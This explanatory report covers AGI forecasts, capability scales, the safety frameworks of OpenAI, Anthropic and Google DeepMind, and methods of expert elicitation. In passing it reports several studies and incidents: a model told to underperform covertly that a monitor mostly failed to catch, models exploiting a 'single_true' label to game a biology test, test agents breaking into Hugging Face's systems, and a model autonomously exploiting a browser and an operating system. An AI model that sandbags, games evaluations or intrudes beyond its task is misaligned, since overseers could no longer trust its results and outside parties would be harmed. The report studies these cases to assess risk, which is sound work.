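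When the OECD's experts rated AI in November 2024, the most advanced robots worked well in structured surroundings on tasks defined in advance, but they could not reliably perform tasks with several steps. Loading a dishwasher takes many steps and every kitchen is different, so robots at that level would probably have failed even the housework in the slow scenario, although the rating is now two years old.

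A single system can be just as uneven. If it handled almost all five-day software jobs but its novels still needed heavy rewriting, it would match the moderate scenario on software and only the slow scenario on fiction.

### When AI will count as general

LEAP defines AGI as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be on sale and reasonably cheap to run. This is close to what Morris and colleagues call Expert AGI, though they left the share of tasks open and LEAP sets it at 90%. Because the rule covers every occupation, slow progress in a single one could delay AGI for years.

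Experts gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the panelists do agree before 2100, the experts see a 25% chance that they will do so by 2039, which makes their overall chance of AGI by then about 20%.

Leaders of AI companies expect it much sooner. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. Murphy and colleagues give 2026 to 2029 as the leaders' range for human-level or superhuman AI. The leaders do not share a definition, so these dates do not all refer to the same event.

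The AI Futures Project offers the most detailed argument for early dates. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. From those two figures they inferred that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. This supports early dates because if AI speeds up AI research, better systems arrive sooner and speed it up further.

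Lifland and colleagues also extended recent trends without this feedback, so the argument does not depend entirely on it. The trend in AI's research taste pointed to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI had automated pointed to late 2027, and workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up pointed to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is less convincing than it looks, because they draw on overlapping evidence from a few companies and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR also gave a wide range for the overall speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given a less than 4% chance of an AI speed-up that large by November. Either AI had improved far faster than the model predicted, or METR's estimate was too high.

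When the institute asked LEAP's panelists in 2025 about AI's main cognitive limitations, they gave reasons to expect slower progress, including inaccuracy, shallow reasoning, poor long-term memory, difficulty applying knowledge to new situations, weak continual learning and limited physical skills. Under LEAP's definition, AI could overcome most of these limitations and still fall short of AGI if the rest kept it from mastering one office job.

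Kokotajlo, who leans towards early dates, wrote in late 2025 that AI had overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years, but thought that learning continually from experience and learning from small amounts of data might be real obstacles. Most people do both whenever they start a new job. An important question is therefore whether AI that excels at coding and AI research will soon be able to learn every other occupation. The AI Futures Project's model does not settle this, since the group calls its translation from AI research skills to general ability "very rough".

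The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters answered different questions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while LEAP's panelists had to allow for that possibility. The panelists also answered in April and May, six months before Lifland and colleagues published their update. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and widely recognised, all of which could take time. But top-expert-dominating AI requires more skill than LEAP's AGI, because it has to match the top experts instead of the 90th percentile. Definitions alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the gap between a 20% chance by 2039 and at least a 35% chance before 2028.

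### What to do about uneven ability

Rating an AI system with a single level requires deciding how much its weaknesses count. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) averages scores in ten areas of human cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and compares AI with a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These averages don't show that both systems have "jagged" profiles, with strong results in areas that depend on knowledge and severe weaknesses elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories.

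Suppose a system is tested in ten equally weighted areas and scores at the 99th percentile in nine and the 20th in the other. Its average of 91 makes it look nearly complete. It would rate as Exceptional under a rule based on "most tasks" and below Competent under a rule that requires a minimum in every area. All three descriptions are accurate, but only the last would be useful to an employer who needed the tenth ability.

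*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Google DeepMind paper, proposes reporting an AI system's performance as a profile across ten mental faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition. Testers would give the system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same private tasks, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. Outperforming half of this sample is easier than reaching Competent on the older Levels of AGI scale, which compares systems with skilled adults.

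A profile would show the weakness in the imaginary system at once. But Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are still lacking for large parts of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so nobody can yet draw a complete profile. They also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools. This reflects how people use AI, but it means the same model can have different profiles in different products. A profile covers only what a system *can* do, and separate tests are needed for how willing it is to take risks or how well its behaviour fits human values.

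A profile also has no single arrival date for forecasters to predict. LEAP dealt with this by asking which scenario "best matches" AI progress overall, and told panelists that progress may be slow in some areas and rapid in others. Every panelist can answer that question, but each decides privately how much each task matters. If AI in 2030 is far better at software than at housework, a programmer might choose rapid progress and a robotics engineer slow progress, even if they agree on the facts.

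*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a scale with minimum requirements. A system's score in each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. Each level sets a threshold for each family, and a system must meet all of them to reach the level, so one serious weakness is enough to hold it back. This rule suits claims that AI can replace people in every kind of work, and LEAP's requirement that AI match people in every occupation works in a similar way.

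A scale that rates a system by its weakest ability can badly understate its danger. Morris and colleagues warned that an AI might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Such a system could help someone make a weapon even though its poor scores in other areas kept it at a low level. Danger may depend most on a system's strongest ability, which is why developers' safety policies set thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities.

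## Danger levels set by AI developers

Anthropic published the first safety policy built on thresholds of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now differ in how firmly a level binds the company.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

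OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Category | High | Critical |
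|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |
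| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, since it could do damage from inside the company that is training it. Staff compare test results with "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a level but do not determine it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

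The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had four levels and a category for persuasion. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025 because it thought persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and quoted the old Critical level, which described content able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. A model that could produce such content could do severe harm through the people it persuaded. OpenAI now covers part of the subject, "harmful manipulation", in a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European law.

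The 2025 rewrite also did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to a model at Critical, the top level, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. The company had to work out much of its response sixteen months later, when such a model appeared.

### Cybersecurity from February to November 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. By September 1, about seven months after the first High rating, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the definition of Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra, its first Critical model, two days later.

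OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence, which came from benchmarks and from attacks on real software. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards taking control of the program. Astra scored 100%, but memory probably helped. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different old flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

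In the more persuasive tests, OpenAI's security experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and gave it no ideas or directions after that. Astra broke into the browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

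An outside company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One part of the Critical definition requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", which one browser and one operating system hardly satisfy. The browser attack fits the other part better, since Astra had only a general goal and planned everything itself. The rating is reasonable, but it depended on judgement as well as test scores.

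OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It encrypted the stored copies of the model and monitored every use of Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alarms page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for Sol.

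Earlier in the summer, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which suggests that the main failure was in how it protected its own testing. A policy that focuses on release can miss dangers that arise earlier, and OpenAI now plans to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

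### Ratings given as a precaution

Companies have assigned models a higher danger level in biology without being sure that the models had reached it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the third of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI did the same two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

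In September 2026 OpenAI was still calling its High rating in biology precautionary. These are GPT-6 Astra's results on the four tests for that level:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
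| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The fourth, 80%, is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the one on practical knowledge only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct. That test has 60 questions, so the scores imply that Astra answered 38 correctly and that OpenAI credited it with 16 more it had declined to answer fully. The rule is sensible because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions may still know the answers, but it means that better safety training makes the model's true ability harder to measure.

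A high score for answering questions is still far from showing that a model can help a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI says that studies of people doing laboratory work with AI may eventually change its conclusion. It is also considering retiring two of the four tests because models may be close to the highest useful score.

The Critical level has four tests of its own, which involve predictions such as how a mutation will change a protein. Astra missed the threshold on all of them. The thresholds are preliminary, and OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of them. Such measurements can be unreliable. In one test, which OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some versions of the model inferred that there was only one because the label of a setting contained "single_true".

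GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, stayed at High in biology. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a clear step up. Its most important finding was that an early version, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. This repair did not change the biology rating, because the rating describes what the model can do rather than how well the safeguards work.

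On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the threshold at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Because of that doubt, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, even though its policy did not require one.

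OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was below High in self-improvement in September. It fixed about 78% of 41 real research bugs, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days, but this fell short of OpenAI's threshold. Within eleven weeks, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first publicly released model to reach High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached this level, but doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough if they were ever really needed.

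Acting before there is proof makes sense when a mistake could kill thousands of people, but it makes the levels less informative. A reader can't tell whether a model rated "High" definitely helps novices or only might.

### Anthropic's move away from safety levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions.

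Version 3.0, of February 2026, largely replaced this structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it promises only its own part. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

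Anthropic's plans for itself can differ greatly from its recommendations for the industry. For new kinds of weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. ASL-3 is now mainly the name of a set of protections. Anthropic recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even a well-funded team could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe with such weapons. That would probably require security able to stop most operations by the world's leading state hackers.

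Whether a model moves up a level now depends mostly on an argument about evidence, which Anthropic publishes in its Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers.

The threshold for automated research has the most precise definition. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also reaches the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year makes AI training nine times as effective, a year at double speed must make it 81 times as effective.

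METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is close to this threshold, but the estimate's range runs from well below the threshold to well above it. Anthropic also compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. So people can disagree about whether a model has crossed even a numerical threshold.

GovAI judged that, on balance, it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It also thought the effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted. This seems right, but the old promise had the advantage that anyone could tell whether Anthropic had broken it. It is much harder to tell when a company has fallen short of a recommendation.

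### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework's thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the points where a model without special precautions could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company also sets an alert threshold below each level so that it can prepare before a model reaches that level. Internal councils approve the response.

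In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical level. OpenAI has two levels and no formal warning stage like this one, though its August 7 statement about Astra served much the same purpose. The companies also disagree about which dangers to include. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its list.

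### Whether a level needs a probability

None of these levels includes a probability of harm. The main argument for leaving it out is that companies can test a capability now, and engineers can act on the result before anyone is hurt. There have been too few AI-assisted pandemics to estimate how often they happen, and even decades without a disaster would not settle whether the yearly risk was one in a thousand or one in a million. Researchers are building models that convert test scores into probabilities of harm, but these models need assumptions about attackers and defences that the tests do not provide.

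This argument depends on the tests being accurate, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on them. To check whether it would notice, OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment shows that a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, but it does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

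Critics also object that the policies never say how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI released Astra because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A yearly chance of one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand could count as sufficient, depending on who is judging, and readers cannot tell which OpenAI had in mind. Two people who agree about every test result could therefore still disagree about whether the company should have released the model.

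The people who judge how dangerous a model is work for the company that wants to sell it. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and reported, among other lapses, that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed tests were worse. The lapse was minor and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it, but few companies in regulated industries could double the time allowed after missing a deadline. Outside testers help, but they often have to hurry. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later. The UK's AI Security Institute ran out of time to test how well monitors could follow GPT-6 Astra when it works as an agent.

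Developers can also change their rules shortly before a model becomes subject to them. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Some revisions make the rules stricter, such as the monitoring OpenAI added in August 2026, and a policy written in 2023 was bound to need corrections. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can judge them, but they cannot block them.

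*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes five risk tiers and would let governments decide whether the riskier systems can be trained or released. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. A system's tier depends on how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with none of them faces no special rules. If a system has two, the developer must register it before training and show the authorities before release that the risk of major harm is below an authorised limit. If it has all three, the authorities must approve the safety plan before training begins. The top tier covers systems that exceed a cap on computing power. Aguirre would ban these systems until countries agree to lift the cap.

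This addresses the complaints about self-grading and unstated risk, at least on paper, because someone other than the developer sets a limit and checks it. But the developer would still have to show that the risk is below the limit, and capability thresholds were designed to avoid that calculation. The tiers may also suit specialised systems poorly. A program that was excellent at designing viruses, but could do nothing else and acted only when told to, would have one of the three properties. It would face lighter rules than a general-purpose office assistant, although OpenAI's biology category would cover it.

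### Predicting when a model will reach a level

Some of developers' short-range predictions about their own levels have held up fairly well. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were approaching High in biology, and it applied that rating the next month. In August 2026 it issued a warning about Astra, 25 days before the Critical rating. These are weak tests of foresight, because the company already had early versions of the models and decided the ratings itself.

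A developer may drop a danger level before a longer forecast about it can be checked. A 2024 forecast of when OpenAI would rate a model High for persuasion can't be checked, because OpenAI has since removed the category. In February 2026 Anthropic said that AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job, was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the table of thresholds now in force has no entry for that capability. Forecasts of when Anthropic would declare a model ASL-4 have a similar problem, since the company no longer organises its thresholds around those levels.

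A forecast tied to the ability itself is more durable. Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That is nearly the same event as reaching Anthropic's threshold for replacing all its researchers, so their forecast can serve as a rough one for that level. If they are right, at least one developer should cross its most demanding research threshold by the end of 2027, whatever the threshold is then called. The company could officially declare the crossing earlier, as a precaution, or later, if its leaders dispute the evidence.

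## How experts are asked for their estimates

Elicitation is the procedure that turns a person's judgement into a stated probability. Seemingly minor choices, such as how many options to list or whether to ask for a percentage or odds, can change the answer a great deal. LEAP is a useful case because Murphy and colleagues published its methods in detail, and critics then found a serious mistake in how the institute reported one of the answers.

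### From the invitation to the answer

Organisers first decide whose opinions they want. AI company staff made up 36% of the experts invited to LEAP and policy researchers 16%, but each of the panel's four professional groups counts for a quarter of the overall expert figures. This stops the largest group from dominating, though the choice of equal weights is a judgement. Murphy and colleagues also removed two experts and 35 members of the public who had rushed through the surveys and written almost nothing to explain their answers.

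The organisers then define the event, ideally precisely enough that everyone forecasts the same thing. When LEAP asked about AI-discovered drugs, panelists had to predict a share of sales revenue, count only recently approved drugs, and ignore any found with AI methods from 2022 or earlier. Without the cut-off date, drugs found with decades-old software might have counted. Even careful definitions can fail, and the institute dropped a question about AI in school classrooms from its analysis because forecasters had read it in opposing ways.

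Forecasters also need a base rate, a figure for how things stand now or how often such events have happened before. In 2025 LEAP told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, and the median expert predicted 18% for 2030. The researchers who produced the 2% figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Measured from that midpoint, the same 18% forecast implies just over fourfold growth instead of ninefold. Panelists who think in multiples might have answered 37% if they had seen the newer figure.

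LEAP takes answers in several forms:

| Form of answer | Example from LEAP | What the panelist enters |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | Whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by a given date | One percentage |
| Points spread over levels | AI's impact on society by 2040 | Six percentages that add up to 100 |
| Quantiles | Share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 | Three figures, for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles |
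| Point estimate | Share of panelists who will call shallow reasoning a serious limitation of AI in 2030 | One best guess |

Quantiles show how unsure a forecaster is. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value they think the true figure has a 25% chance of falling below. For work hours, the median expert's three figures were 9%, 18% and 28%. Someone who answered 17%, 18% and 19% would have the same central forecast but far more confidence in it. If a panelist's 25th percentile is higher than their 50th, the answer contradicts itself and the institute discards it. Checks of this kind affect less than 1% of forecasts.

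Panelists also explain their answers in writing. Human judges and language models award prizes for the best explanations, using criteria that the institute keeps secret so that nobody can tailor an explanation to them. The organisers use the written answers to design later surveys. In the first wave, panelists described AI's cognitive limitations in their own words. The organisers turned these answers into a list, and in the second wave they asked what share of the panel would consider each limitation serious in 2030.

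Panelists can change their forecasts for a short time after each wave opens, and only the final version counts. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to repeat some questions every year. It first did so in spring 2026, with the impact scale.

### Letting experts learn from one another

A survey collects what each expert already thinks. Other procedures let experts hear the arguments of people who disagree with them before they give a final estimate.

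The oldest of these is the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s. Experts send their estimates and reasons to a facilitator, who returns an anonymous summary to the group and asks for new estimates. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous professor, and for the professor to back down. The main danger is that experts who have learned nothing new move towards the middle only because it is the middle, which makes the final answers look more certain than the first ones.

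The IDEA protocol is a variant of Delphi. Its name stands for four steps:

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question alone and makes a private estimate.
2. Discuss. The experts see the group's estimates and talk through their differences with a facilitator.
3. Estimate. Each expert privately makes a second, final estimate.
4. Aggregate. The facilitator combines the final estimates mathematically, so the experts never have to agree.

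The discussion is mainly for sharing evidence and clearing up misreadings. If half the group had understood LEAP's classroom question one way and half the other, a short conversation would probably have revealed this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, follow the protocol because there is little data on the harm AI has caused so far. They ask each expert for a most likely value and a confidence interval around it. They also break each risk into steps and ask about them separately, which suits specialists who know a lot about one step and little about the rest.

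A persuasion tournament adds competition and much more time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes one that ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants first made their own forecasts. The organisers then put them into teams, which debated the questions, agreed on a team forecast and wrote up the best arguments for it, along with the arguments for higher and lower numbers. Writing down the other side's case makes it harder to dismiss. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were hoped to lead the two groups to agree on good predictions, but they did not converge.

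The extra effort took up months of the tournament participants' time. A monthly panel could hardly require that much, so LEAP gives up most of the benefits of debate to track opinion over time.

### Rewarding honest answers

People may have reasons to misstate their beliefs. A professor might avoid an extreme number for fear of looking foolish, and a campaigner might exaggerate. A proper scoring rule is a reward formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating their true beliefs.

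The best-known example is the Brier score. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better. The table shows the score that a person who believes an event is 70% likely should expect for each of four possible answers.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
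|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Forecasters get their lowest expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, whatever it is. If *p* is the probability a forecaster believes and *q* is the one they state, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The stated probability affects only the second term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

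Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome is essential because scoring by the plain distance would reward false certainty. Someone who believed an event was 70% likely would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for answering 70%, but only 0.30 for answering 100%. LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities and the squared error for point estimates. For quantiles it uses a rule that penalises errors unevenly. At the 25th percentile, for example, guessing too high is penalised three times as heavily as guessing too low by the same amount, which encourages the forecaster to give a value that the outcome has only a 25% chance of falling below.

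These scoring rules can fail to reward honest forecasts of AI danger when payment isn't proportional to the score. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the best forecasters can encourage extreme answers, because a cautious forecaster rarely finishes first.

The Brier score also gives people very little reason to be careful with small probabilities. Someone who believes an event has a one-in-a-million chance but answers 1% overstates the probability by a factor of ten thousand, yet this worsens their score by only about 0.0001 on average. Answering 80% when they believe 70% worsens it by a hundred times as much.

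### When no outcome will settle the question

A scoring rule can grade a forecast only once the outcome is known. People who forecast whether humanity will go extinct by 2100 would wait decades for their scores, and no one would be alive to reward those who correctly predicted extinction. Forecasts of AI's impact on society may be hard to score even after the date they cover, because people in 2040 could still disagree about whether AI has mattered more than electricity.

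Intersubjective resolution uses a panel's judgement to settle a forecast when the facts are unavailable. LEAP uses reliable data wherever it can. If the data do not exist when a forecast falls due, the organisers will then ask the panelists to estimate the true value. For future waves, they are also considering methods that compare panelists' forecasts with one another and do not require a known outcome.

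One such method is reciprocal scoring, which divides forecasters into groups that can't communicate and rewards each person for predicting another group's median forecast. Members of that group are trying to predict the first group's median in the same way. The most obvious thing for both groups to rely on is the evidence about the question itself. But they could also converge on something else they have in common, such as a famous number from a newspaper, and earn full rewards for repeating it.

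*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews the main experiment, which Karger and colleagues published in 2021. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, a proper scoring rule, or no scoring, on questions whose answers the researchers could check. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than no scoring. It did slightly worse than the proper scoring rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. People in these two groups spent about the same amount of time on each question and consulted about the same number of sources.

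The result is encouraging, but the set-up was closer to scoring people against a trusted stand-in for the truth than to having two groups predict each other. A second study used the method on a question with no observable outcome, so it could not test accuracy. The evidence on the accuracy of reciprocal scoring therefore comes from questions with observable outcomes, where forecasts could have been scored directly.

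According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), forecasters in the 2022 tournament also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, in the hope that this would require them to understand opposing views. In both groups, those who best predicted others' answers gave much lower estimates of extinction risk than those who did so worst.

This could mean that people who understand both sides worry less. The result could also arise because most people assume that others think roughly as they do, so anyone whose forecast is close to the typical one will predict the group well without understanding its arguments. A person with an unusual view would score badly even if the view were correct.

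### The dispute over "23% rapid"

A forecast of a panel's judgment can easily be mistaken for the probability of an event. In November 2025, the institute published LEAP's 23% figure for rapid progress as the chance of that scenario, but it was the expected share of panelists who would pick the scenario as the best match in 2030.

Yarrow Bouchard, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), first objected that the institute had dropped the words "best matching" from its account of the results. The institute quickly accepted this. Bouchard then raised the larger problem of treating a predicted vote share as a probability, and titotal worked out its consequences. There are three different questions here:

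- How likely is rapid progress by 2030?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked panelists the last of these questions. A footnote in the white paper described the second question, and the main text presented the answers as if panelists had answered the first.

In titotal's example, someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. This person also thinks that the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if progress is slower. There are two ways for the panel to choose "rapid":

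| What happens | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is rapid and the panel says so | 23% × 90% | 21% |
| Progress is slower but the panel says "rapid" | 77% × 20% | 15% |
| The panel says "rapid" | | 36% |

The person's honest answer to the second question is therefore 36%, although their belief about AI is still 23%. The two figures would differ even if the panel did not lean towards "rapid". If the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the answer would be 28%.

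The same reasoning can be used to work back from an answer to the belief behind it. If the average panelist had answered the second question this way, and shared titotal's assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% would imply a belief in rapid progress of about 4%. If the panelist instead assumed that the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress was rapid, the same answer would imply 16%. Nobody knows what the panelists assumed, so the published figure can't be converted into a probability of rapid progress.

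Asking people to predict a vote share can also hide how likely they think an event is, as Bouchard illustrates with a volcano. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again. Almost all will say yes or almost all will say no, so someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely might reasonably answer 100%, and someone who thinks it 49% likely might answer 0%.

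The scoring rule resolves this puzzle, at least in theory. LEAP scores such predictions by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the volcano, a person who believes the chance is 51% should answer 51%, which is the probability Bouchard wanted. LEAP's question would likewise measure the chance of each scenario if the panel were sure to be unanimous and correct about AI in 2030. The panel's likely errors and disagreements distort that measurement.

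But panelists would have to know which rule applied and what it implied. In another of titotal's examples, the same beliefs make the best prediction 35% of the panel under squared error and 20% under plain distance. Few people would probably work this out in the middle of a survey, after reading more than three pages of scenario descriptions. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later admitted misunderstanding the question.

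The institute asked about the panel's vote in 2030 because it can score forecasts against that vote, whereas the forecasters may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's organisers, also argued that the format separates an individual's stubbornness from the group's judgement. A forecaster who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction of what colleagues will say, and researchers can reward accuracy.

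titotal accepted the case for scoring but replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. A person who answers 50% might think rapid progress as likely as not and trust the panel to recognise it. Another might give the same answer in the belief that panelists choose at random.

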